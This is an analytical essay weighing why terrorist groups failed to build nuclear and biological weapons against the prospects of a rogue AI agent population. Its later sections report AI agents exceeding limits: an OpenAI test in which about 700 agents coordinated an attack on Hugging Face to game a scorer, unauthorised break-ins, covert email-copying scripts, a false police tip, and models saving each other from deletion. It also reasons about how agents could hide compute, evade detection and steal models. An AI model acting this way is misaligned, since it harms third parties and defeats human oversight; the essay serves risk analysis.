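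The Soviet programme made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, and another reviewer, Jacques Hymans, asks how it achieved anything if it was so badly organised. He suggests that its size and confusion gave scientists room to avoid political interference, whereas those in Iraq's smaller programme could not escape interference from Saddam Hussein. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were far from free, and that the head of South Africa's programme used his freedom for personal gain. The South African case shows that freedom isn't enough for a programme to succeed, but it doesn't refute Hymans's account of the Soviet one. She also credits some Soviet directors with overcoming the system's faults, which is quite close to his suggestion.

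The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, was secret too. But the government could put thousands of people behind a guarded fence, and Los Alamos's director, Robert Oppenheimer, encouraged the different teams to work together. Secrecy does much less damage to a programme that has to hide only from distant outsiders than to a group in a city, which has to hide from its neighbours and often from its own members.

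### Al-Qaeda's failed programmes

Al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons partly because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Egert cites a remark to this effect by Ayman al-Zawahiri, then the group's deputy leader.

According to Leitenberg, al-Qaeda gave its biological work in Afghanistan to a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree who had tested blood and urine samples in the army. It also paid a Pakistani with a doctorate in microbiology to buy equipment in Europe and find a dangerous strain of anthrax, but he failed, and the group never obtained such a strain. Two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists also offered their services, but as far as anyone knows, they gave the biological work no useful help.

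Al-Qaeda's nuclear effort hardly got started. A former member testified in an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, but there is no good evidence that it ever acquired any usable in a bomb. Al-Qaeda then lost its Afghan bases in the American-led invasion of late 2001.

Every explanation so far partly fits al-Qaeda, but its most immediate problem was recruitment. The group had money, camps and a friendly government in Kabul. It evidently could not attract a competent microbiologist willing to do the work in Afghanistan, and hiring one remotely did not solve the problem.

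### When cheaper methods are enough

Al-Qaeda carried out its most destructive attack, on 11 September 2001, without any of this technology. It hijacked airliners, spent roughly half a million dollars and killed nearly 3,000 people. A group that can do that has little practical reason to spend a decade on a weapon that may never work.

Ackerman and Jacome, like Dolnik, find that most terrorists stick to familiar methods. They cite a University of Maryland database of 517 cases from 1990 to 2016 in which non-state actors pursued or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these cases, 400 involved chemicals and only 18 involved nuclear weapons.

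Egert gives an extreme example of the same choice. The Islamic State briefly held the Mosul Dam in 2014, and he asks why such a group would bother with a biological weapon when destroying the dam could have drowned half a million people. But the group did not destroy it, which suggests that even very violent groups are not simply trying to kill as many people as possible.

Lack of need explains the absence of some technologies much better than the absence of others. Insurgents can buy phones, so they don't need to make chips, and smugglers can pay for a satellite connection instead of launching satellites. Fighter jets would be useful to many groups, but missiles and drones do part of the same job for far less money. Nuclear weapons have no cheap substitute, and Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted them, so the obstacles to getting them must explain more of why no group has them.

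### Eight steps in a row

These obstacles are worse in combination. If a project has eight independent steps and a group has an 80% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At 95% per step, the chance is about 66%.

Now suppose the group still has an 80% chance of success on each try but can try each step up to three times. It fails a step only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. Its chance of completing all eight steps is then 0.992⁸, or about 94%. In this example, two extra tries at each step help more than raising the success rate per try from 80% to 95%.

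Experts can overlook how the steps add up. Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the process from beginning to end, he thought at each stage of something else the terrorists would need to know or someone else they would have to recruit, and he concluded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way.

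In real projects, the outcomes of different steps are correlated. A well-led team with good people is likely to do well at most steps. If a single factor such as leadership decided all eight, the group would complete the project 80% of the time instead of 17%. Repeated tries at one step are also correlated, which makes them less useful. If a group fails because nobody in it has the right skill, the third try will fail like the first. If that were the only cause of failure, extra tries would not help, and the chance of completing the project would remain 17%.

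Groups also can't retry a step as often as they like, because a failed attempt may cause an accident, use up scarce material or attract the police. In the table, a group again gets three attempts per step, each with an 80% chance of success, but any failed attempt may also end the whole project.

| Chance that a failed try ends the project | Chance of completing all eight steps |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 94% |
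| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 17% |

Much of a state's advantage comes from being able to fail safely and try again. Two failed nuclear tests embarrassed the Livermore laboratory, but it stayed open and later designed many of America's nuclear weapons. A terrorist group whose first nuclear test failed would probably have used up all its fissile material and revealed its work to the world. Even the United States could not test its uranium bomb before using it, because it had no enriched uranium to spare.

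The same calculation helps explain why groups did so well with boats and roadside bombs, which they could lose without ending the whole effort.

### Whether such weapons are within a group's reach

After Aum's sarin attack and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, several prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with unconventional weapons within five or ten years, according to Leitenberg. They included the political scientist Graham Allison. No such attack had happened by 2018, when Leitenberg rated the threat as very low. The four or five nuclear weapons experts he consulted agreed with him that building a bomb would not be simple even for a group that already had enough enriched uranium. Hymans calls the idea of a lone terrorist making such weapons in a basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy".

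Mackenzie and Spinardi stress the importance of tacit knowledge, but concede that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American government experiment that asked three young physicists, none of whom knew how nuclear weapons worked, to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to obtain fissile material, shape it or hide from anyone, so the experiment did not test most of the steps in building a bomb.

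Ackerman and Jacome agree with the sceptics that a true weapon of mass destruction is currently out of reach in all but a few scenarios. They are more worried about the future, because equipment is getting smaller and safer to use and technical education has moved online. These changes would make success more likely at some of the eight steps and failure less damaging at others.

People who think nuclear terrorism is feasible disagree with skeptics less than it seems. They usually assume that the group would get its fissile material, or a finished bomb, from a state, and hardly anyone argues that a terrorist group could produce the material itself. An attack with such a bomb would be a catastrophe, but it would not mean that the group had reached state-level technology on its own.

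The dispute about biology is partly about what counts as a weapon. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet facility in Sverdlovsk, and Hymans says it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet Soviet scientists spent several more years trying to produce a satisfactory military weapon. He infers that killing at random is easier than making a weapon an army would want. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that the leak was an accident, and that an agent is not a weapon until somebody has worked out how to deliver it. Hymans is surely right that a terrorist needs less precision than an army, but the anthrax in his example came from a large state programme.

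### Inability or lack of effort

None of the 18 nuclear cases in the Maryland database produced a bomb, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that groups can't build one. If each case had an independent 15% chance of success, there would still be about a 5% probability of seeing no successes in 18 cases, so the record can't rule out lower chances. Many of the 18 were probably not serious projects. If only three were, the record can't rule out a chance of success as high as about 63%. The best evidence that groups can't build a bomb is therefore the trouble that well-funded states have had with the same work.

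The most capable groups also seem not to have tried. Ackerman and Jacome think Hezbollah would be much better placed to use such weapons than any Sunni jihadist group, because of its resources and Iranian technical help. But they see no current motive for it to use them against the West. Leitenberg expects the same restraint from Hezbollah and Hamas. Groups that govern people and depend on a sponsor have a lot to lose. The groups known to have tried hard were less capable or worse led, so Hezbollah may be able to do more than their failures suggest.

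Serious attempts are rare in biology as well. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind. Leitenberg attributes the letters to a highly trained researcher at America's leading biodefence laboratory, whose skills and equipment a state had paid for. When the Islamic State held Mosul, it never found two medical radiation sources stored at the city's university, and apparently didn't look for them.

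Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, suggests that if these weapons are so hard to develop, it might be better to let hostile groups waste their time on them. Ouagrham-Gormley objects that a project impossible in one setting may be possible in another, and that leaving a group alone gives it the stable conditions it needs. Ackerman and Jacome add that one successful attack could encourage other groups by proving it can be done, as happened with armed drones. If so, many more groups could start trying even if the work were no easier.

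## What AI agents outside human control have done so far

There are decades of evidence about what armed groups can build. The record for AI agents is much shorter and comes mostly from tests, some of which got out of control. By December 2026, nobody appeared to have publicly confirmed a self-sustaining rogue AI population. But agents had broken into several organisations without permission, and in July about 700 of them had attacked one company together.

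### What counts as losing control

*Signals in the Noise* reports that nobody had tested its detection methods on a real case by June 2026, because nobody had confirmed one. It also reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, had documented hundreds of incidents, such as agents deceiving their users. The paper treats these incidents as warning signs rather than full loss of control.

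Others use "loss of control" more broadly. In November the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A UN scientific panel defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The July attack arguably met that definition for a few days, although once people intervened, they could stop the agents.

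In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October that agents had already broken into other people's systems and broken out of their own test environments, but that full escape was still hypothetical.

News from the following weeks gives no good reason to revise that. Outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems in November. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation, although the US homeland security secretary had repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible.

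Several organisations count incidents, but they count different things:

- The Loss of Control Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double its June total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). It relies on users' posts on X, so publicity about the July attack may explain part of the rise.
- METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had documented 44 cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some involved agents that merely faked their results.
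- California sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges that the company admitted at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits, according to Volny's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. OpenAI disputes the suit.

None of these is a count of rogue populations.

### Tests of the separate abilities

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, April 2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's files out of its developer's systems, installing copies on new computers, and keeping them running. The team tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. In 15 of the groups, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine groups.

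That is a low bar, because a model that succeeded only 7% of the time would have about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%). The models could start copies on rented computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly.

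In later tests, Xudong Pan, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, and his colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves after instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). This is evidence of what the models can do when encouraged, but it is little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted.

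Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a study of small models on 12 October. UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers ran a model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the model would need about a month to write a million tokens.

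In another of Anthropic's experiments, a Chinese open-weight model called GLM-5.2 installed a smaller model, rather than a copy of itself, on devices in a simulated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth, but the researchers had made the devices easy to enter. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but still made mistakes when combining them.

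Anthropic estimates that small models could manage the whole process by the end of 2026. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he would have guessed the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied computer worms since the early 2000s, expects such models eventually but thinks they will mainly change who does the work of attacking devices. Even if Anthropic is right about the date, models this small would start out much less capable than frontier models.

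### The July attack on Hugging Face

The most revealing incident began as an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the company launched tens of thousands of agents in early July, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way, and most of the agents that made contact with one another had been assigned such programs.

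On the evening of 8 July, one agent posted a request for help where other agents could find it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents developed a rough division of labour. One agent took over the notes of another that was running out of computing budget, and issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might help the other agents. Agents could put a hold on shared work or veto it. Some ignored the holds, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After a case of mistaken identity on 13 July,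 at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures.

The agents put all this effort into cheating on the test. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they assumed in their written reasoning that it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents had worked out the answers within hours and could have got a perfect score by handing them in. Instead, they spent the next several days trying to fool the check they expected, and METR saw no sign that they found a general way to do it.

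Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. METR found one agent that called the activity malicious and did not take part.

During the attack, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and took four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

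METR's account has weaknesses. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. The researchers had too much text to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The basic counts are probably more reliable than the stories about individual agents.

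### How the attack ended

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all eleven main coordinators had stopped by then or stopped soon after. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs, but does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. At least one assumed the loss of access was a server fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. OpenAI later deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents.

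The behaviour was harder to stop than the individual agents. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while dealing with a security problem, but new agents were communicating again two days later. After 13 July, more agents found the main board and adopted its system of signatures. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traced the behaviour back to May and blamed failures of both security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends).

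But the agents depended on OpenAI to keep going. The company started each new wave and paid for the computers it ran on, and the message board lasted because OpenAI kept supplying agents to use it.

### Other incidents in 2026

Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several more cases. Claude models got into three organisations' systems between April and July, and a Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government statistics portal in June. In July, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. METR also notes reports that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, and cites a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests.

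Outsiders discovered another group of agents, which was looking for the most popular entrance to Chengdu Zoo. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes how the volunteer group Swarmchasers traced the agents to a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent. The agents had tried to get past a map service's defences against bots, but the volunteers found no evidence that the agents had reached private systems or coordinated in real time. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of other companies' models. They had gone beyond their task, but their owner could switch them off.

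Some incidents went no further than preparation. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

### Hidden agents inside AI companies

A rogue population might also start on a developer's own computers, which already have the best models and a lot of compute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. It did not report finding one.

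According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic thought an agent might get enough compute to run about one copy of a frontier model. He expected the company to catch an agent within days, or weeks at most, if it tried to do much with that compute. The best models did little better than chance at distinguishing effective plans for escaping oversight from ineffective ones.

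The agents were also poor at business. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, and it earned nothing in any of four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, and the test is weak evidence about whether an agent could support itself by theft. But an AI that managed a San Francisco shop for the company Andon Labs also did badly. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, then put them on sale, and it made scheduling mistakes that closed the shop for three days.

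The companies could withdraw from METR's assessment without any announcement, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims. METR expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, so its findings from February and March may understate what newer agents can do. It tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

### What each case lacked

| Case | Income of its own | Lasting compute | Survival after discovery | Gain in the agents' own capability |
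| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents, July | None reported | No, mostly OpenAI's computers | No, though later agents found the message board | Shared tools and notes, but the same models |
| Claude and Gemini break-ins | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Agents on Tencent's cloud | None reported | No, the evaluators' computers | None reported | None reported |
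| Anthropic's replication test | Not tested | Only test devices | Not tested | No, it installed a smaller model |
| Small rogue deployment, as METR assessed it | None in a related test | About one copy's worth | Unlikely | Not tested |

Income and compute are closely linked. OpenAI has not published the cost of its agents' runs, but METR used about $400,000 worth of credits just to analyse them. An independent group of that many agents would have to earn or steal large sums to keep working at the same pace. The July agents gained the use of a computer that somebody else had rented, but lost it within days.

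The July agents also came closest to improving themselves. By sharing tools and results, they reached some goals that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But they did not train a better model, and no published account of the other incidents describes agents doing so.

### Whether a population could exist unnoticed

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, about two months after the behaviour began. Volunteers, not Tencent, drew attention to the agents asking about the zoo, and the volunteers think there are probably more such undiscovered groups. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. *Signals in the Noise* concedes that nobody can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public information alone.

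A small group of weak models could be running on badly protected devices without anyone having recognised it. A large population of frontier-level agents would be harder to hide, because only a few cloud companies have the computers to run many such models, and those companies keep records of traffic and payments. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore fairly good evidence that no such population exists, but only weak evidence against a small group of weak models.

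## Which lessons carry over to a rogue AI population

Most of the obstacles that held back armed groups would also make it hard for a rogue AI population to train a frontier model, but several of them would hardly affect agents that only need to keep running and make copies of themselves. The ratings in the table are judgements, since nobody has observed such a population.

| What mattered for human groups | Counterpart for AI agents | Obstacle to running copies? | Obstacle to training a frontier model? |
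| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Abilities that come with the model | Small | Moderate, since developers keep some know-how private |
| Feedback | Tests of code and methods | Small | Large, since big training runs are slow and costly |
| Recruits and loyalty | More copies | Small, though copies share faults | Small, with the same drawback |
| Safe haven | Hidden compute | Moderate | Very large |
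| Commercial goods | Open-weight models | Small, since anyone can download them | They replace training rather than help with it |
| State sponsor | A government or firm that provides compute or models | Useful but not essential | Probably essential |

### Skill and unpublished know-how

Aum had one trained chemist and nobody who could grow bacteria well. A rogue AI population would not run short of specialists in that way, because every copy of a model has all the abilities of the original. It would also keep its expertise after losing a copy, whereas the IRA could lose years of experience through one arrest.

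Those abilities are already broad. *Signals in the Noise* describes a test in which an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store for about $1,000. A human intervened only once, and that turned out to be unnecessary. The agent cut its own running costs tenfold without being asked. It also made up a phone number instead of asking for the real one, which the researchers discovered only when they read the logs. An agent like this could probably do some of the routine work that Conti paid people for.

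But all copies of a model lack the same skills, and training a frontier model may be one of them. Developers publish some of their methods but keep many details private, such as how they select training data and what they do when a large training run goes wrong. A model learns mainly from published text, so it may know less about building a model like itself than its developers do.

The gap in know-how could be fairly small. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, May 2024) describes open developers as lagging more in compute than in technique. Agents that had worked inside an AI company might also have seen its private methods. Missing know-how would probably delay a capable population rather than stop it, as with nuclear weapons design, but a delay of a year or two matters more in AI because the most advanced systems improve every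 few months.

### Cheap tests and expensive ones

Traffickers learned whether a boat worked by sending it to sea, whereas AI agents can test a program in seconds and try again. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by three researchers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, estimates that a team of six mathematicians might need a year and about a million dollars to come up with one promising idea for breaking a code. It estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

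If the thousand attempts cost $300, or 30 cents each, an attempt could be about three million times less likely to succeed than the mathematicians' idea and still be equally good value. These costs are rough guesses, and a thousand poor ideas may contain nothing useful, but the difference in cost is so large that the guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

The calculation applies only to problems whose answers can be checked quickly and with few resources. An agent learns at once whether a stolen password works, but not whether a false identity will last a month or a new training method will work at full scale. Developers use small experiments to predict the results of large training runs, but the large run still takes months and many chips. For agents in hiding, a failed run would also mean months of extra exposure. They could recover from losing attack programs, as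 traffickers recover from losing boats, but a failed frontier run would be a much larger setback, as a failed nuclear test is.

### Copies as a workforce

Ransomware groups worried constantly about informants, but copies of a model don't need wages and are less likely than Conti's staff to leak the group's chats over a grievance. Working separately may also slow them down less. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* cites a study of materials science which found that discovery slowed by more than 50% on average when the people who knew the relevant concepts were several contacts apart. One model has read about all those concepts, so a secretive population of copies would suffer less from this problem than Aum did.

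But copies share faults, so a trick that deceives one will probably deceive many others. Defenders who know which open-weight model the agents use can run it and practise on it as often as they like, which the British Army could never do with the IRA's engineers. If defenders seize a running copy, they may also get its passwords, instructions and records of its contacts.

Random variation between copies helps to some extent. In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) quotes a paper about computer worms driven by AI agents. When one copy of a worm fails to get into a well-protected computer, others try again, each with a fresh line of reasoning, until one succeeds. Retrying works when failure is a matter of luck, but not when the model lacks the ability to break in.

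Copies with different instructions and memories may also work against each other, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July when they ignored holds on shared work. But *Signals in the Noise* cites experiments in which models moved other models' files to a different server to save them from deletion, so copies might protect each other without prior agreement.

Self-improvement makes loyalty a harder problem. An AI that trains a better model, or downloads one to replace itself, can't be sure the new model will share its aims. Human developers have the same difficulty with the models they train. A rogue AI that cared about its aims might therefore hesitate to improve itself, although one that cared only about its current task might not.

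### Hidden compute as a safe haven

Agents could move much faster than the Islamic State, which could not move a foundry when the bombing started. If a model's files take up 5 terabytes, agents could copy them to another site in under an hour and a half over a connection that carries one gigabyte a second. Segerie stresses that a population needs to survive in only one place to spread again, and that a copy could lie dormant on somebody's home computer.

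But a model of that size could not run on the home computer. A common type of server, with eight H100 chips, has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model would need at least eight of these servers, or 64 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. The servers could work on many tasks at once, which would lower the cost of each, but the agents would still have to find all those chips close together and keep paying for them. Smaller models can run on a single computer, but they are less capable.

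Agents might not need their own model. *Signals in the Noise* points out that they could buy access to a commercial one under a false name. They would then depend on a company that can close their account, and the paper regards traffic to the few companies that run frontier models as the most reliable place to look for rogue agents. However, experts interviewed for the paper said that rogue agents' traffic is hard to tell apart from legitimate automated use. A few agents could probably hide among a company's customers for a long time, but it would be much harder for thousands of busy ones.

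### Open-weight models as commercial goods

The Islamic State bought drones whose makers had already solved the hard engineering problems. Agents can likewise get open-weight models for free. Estimates since 2024 have put these models about three months to a year behind the frontier, depending on the measure.

One way to gauge such a lag is by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. *Signals in the Noise* cites a finding that this length doubles about every seven months, and more recent estimates are closer to four. If it doubles every four months, a model three months behind the best one can handle tasks about 60% as long, and a model a year behind can handle tasks only an eighth as long.

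If developers keep publishing open-weight models, a rogue population could switch to each new one and stay roughly the same distance behind the frontier, instead of falling further behind with its original model. Armed groups benefit less when commercial drones improve, because a drone is only a small part of an air force, while the model provides most of an agent's capability.

Downloading published models would not let rogue AIs catch up with defenders, because everyone else can download the same models and the best-equipped defenders have better ones. If developers stopped publishing models, rogue AIs would keep the ones they had but get no new ones.

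### A government or firm as sponsor

A sponsor could help rogue agents do more than they could alone, just as Iran gave the Houthis guidance systems they could not make. The sponsor might provide chips, a frontier model, or a place where nobody shuts the agents down.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes how this could happen. A fifth of its rogue AIs start out with resources from governments that want deniable cyberattacks. Later, a government deploys frontier agents, which rent computers from a cloud company. When the company notices, it or one of its employees copies the model and sells access to it instead of reporting it. The scenario has about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, which was almost certainly too early. But the motives are believable, and Russia already tolerates ransomware gangs for similar reasons.

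A state sponsor would probably want to control the agents. If it succeeded, they would be part of the state's AI programme and no longer rogue. A sponsor is more worrying if it wrongly believes it is in control, or if it tolerates agents because they mostly harm its enemies. Governments have withheld their most dangerous weapons from the groups they arm, and they have similar reasons to withhold frontier models. If a government did give the agents a frontier model, they could copy it, so it would be even harder to recover than the Stinger missiles that the CIA spent years buying back.

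### Frontier training as the large fixed site

A frontier training run, like a uranium enrichment plant, needs a lot of specialised equipment and power. The largest AI data centres now use close to a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. That is enough to run roughly 500,000 to 670,000 advanced chips, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling. One training run doesn't have to use all of them, but it still needs far more chips than a hidden group could easily assemble.

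Even a superpower might struggle to protect a site for building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers an American government project in a desert compound, and points out that satellites could easily observe it and rivals could attack it. The paper also compares AI chips to uranium, because both are essential inputs that governments can try to track.

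Ordinary companies around the world own advanced chips, so a few thousand of them are much easier to get than enough enriched uranium for a bomb. But training a large model on so few chips would be very slow. If a developer trains a model on 500,000 chips in three months, a rogue population with 5,000 chips would need 25 years to do the same with the same methods.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, the population could match that model with a three-month run after a little over four years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. By then the model would be long out of date, and the agents could have downloaded an equally good one years earlier. Training a general-purpose model from scratch would therefore make little sense for a population of this size.

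Agents with much less compute could still improve in several ways:

- They could fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose, such as fraud or avoiding detection.
- They could improve their scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions.
- They could train small, specialised models.
- They could let a model spend longer on each problem, which often produces better answers.

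These steps could make agents much more dangerous without bringing them level with the frontier. Theft could bring them level, at least for a while. An armed group that loots a missile doesn't need a factory to build one, and agents that stole a developer's latest model wouldn't need the data centre used to train it. The stolen model would immediately start to become outdated, and to steal the next one the agents would have to break into a company that could defend itself with better models than theirs. But OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems in July, so theft is probably the most plausible way for a rogue population to reach the frontier.

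### Arguments for and against growth

Segerie argues that if a graphics chip costs $1 an hour to rent and an agent can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for another copy of itself, which can pay for another. He accepts that the number of copies may level off, but he thinks competition between them would favour those that are more capable or better at preserving themselves. He gives a 60% probability that agents able to adapt fully, including by hiding and resisting shutdown, would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

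How fast the copies would multiply depends on their profit and on how long they survive. Suppose a copy earns $1.10 an hour, pays $1 an hour in rent, and needs a week's rent, $168, to start another. It saves 10 cents an hour, so saving enough takes 70 days. If the average copy survives for less than 70 days, the population shrinks. If each copy earns $2 an hour, it can start another after a week, and the population grows as long as the average copy lasts longer than that. Fairly small changes in earnings or policing could therefore decide whether the population spreads or dies out.

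Sceptics in online discussions of AI risk expect rogue agents' profits to disappear because legitimate companies would run better models, buy compute more cheaply and offer the same services for less. This is a good argument about honest work, but it is weaker for crime, because agents that steal compute pay almost nothing for it and no law-abiding company competes with them at fraud.

A second sceptical argument is that the world could keep rogue agents away from most chips. A population that spent millions of dollars on compute would be a large criminal organisation, and the police would have many ways to notice it. Others reply that the agents could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own methods, so finding one would not reveal the rest. Iraqi bombers and Colombian boatbuilders benefited from a similar structure. But even people who expect such cells to survive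 generally accept that they would hold only a small share of the world's chips. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the sceptics are mostly discussing whether rogue agents could catch up, while those who reply are mostly discussing whether they could survive.

The strongest disagreement is over whether a slowdown would help rogue agents. If AI companies paused development for safety reasons, rogue agents could in theory keep improving and overtake them. Sceptics answer that governments able to enforce a pause could also restrict rogue agents' compute. This is only partly convincing, because inspecting a few companies is easier than finding every hidden computer. But a rogue population would make most of its progress by downloading or stealing new models, and a pause would stop the supply. The population would then have to rely on its own research, with few chips.

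### How much skilled labour changes

Other people think the comparison with human groups fails because no armed group has ever had as much skilled labour as a rogue AI population could. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which would equal a million researchers if their work simply added up. They allow that the overall speed-up might be only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

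The example describes research by a developer or a government, not by AIs in hiding. AI research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers, and a hidden population would be short of chips for both. The more copies it ran, the easier it would be to find. Developers would also have much more of the same kind of labour.

The best reply is that rogue agents could use their labour to break into computers, deceive people and find human allies, which require fewer chips than AI research. Skill came closest to being a necessary condition for human groups, so this is a serious reason to doubt predictions based on them. It suggests that a rogue population could attempt many more projects than Aum or the IRA could, but not that it would catch up with the frontier.

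Falling behind the frontier also matters less where attack is easier than defence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attack is easier with engineered diseases, and against power and water systems whose operators leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. An agent a year behind the frontier could still exploit a flaw published five years ago. A rogue population can therefore stay well behind the best models and still do severe harm, as Iraqi insurgents did with bombs far less advanced than the American army's weapons.

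### Where profiles of human adversaries fail

Threat analysts have started to examine which of their methods would work on a rogue AI. *Signals in the Noise* adapts a standard attacker profile, which covers the adversary, its capabilities, its infrastructure and its victims. Analysts can observe an AI's capabilities and infrastructure, so those parts carry over fairly well. The part on the adversary does not, because an AI has no associates or ideology to investigate and its aims may make little sense to people. The AI may also finish in hours what would take a human group weeks.

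An experienced investigator interviewed for the paper called the comparison with human groups "more restrictive than helpful". When a new Russian-backed hacking group appears, analysts already know much about its likely aims, budget and legal worries. They would know none of this about a rogue AI, which the investigator likened to an alien invasion. A second interviewee still found the comparison useful, as long as analysts say which assumptions they borrow from it.

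The investigator's point is fair but somewhat overstated. A rogue AI would come from a known developer, or from a published model that anyone can study, and *Signals in the Noise* accepts that this history would help at first. Their origin would become harder to trace as the agents moved to their own computers. They would still need compute, and that need is probably a better guide to what they will do next than their aims are.

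Signs that an account belongs to a machine would also become less useful. One agent worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, which no person could do. A later agent could hide this sign by pausing each day for as long as a person sleeps.

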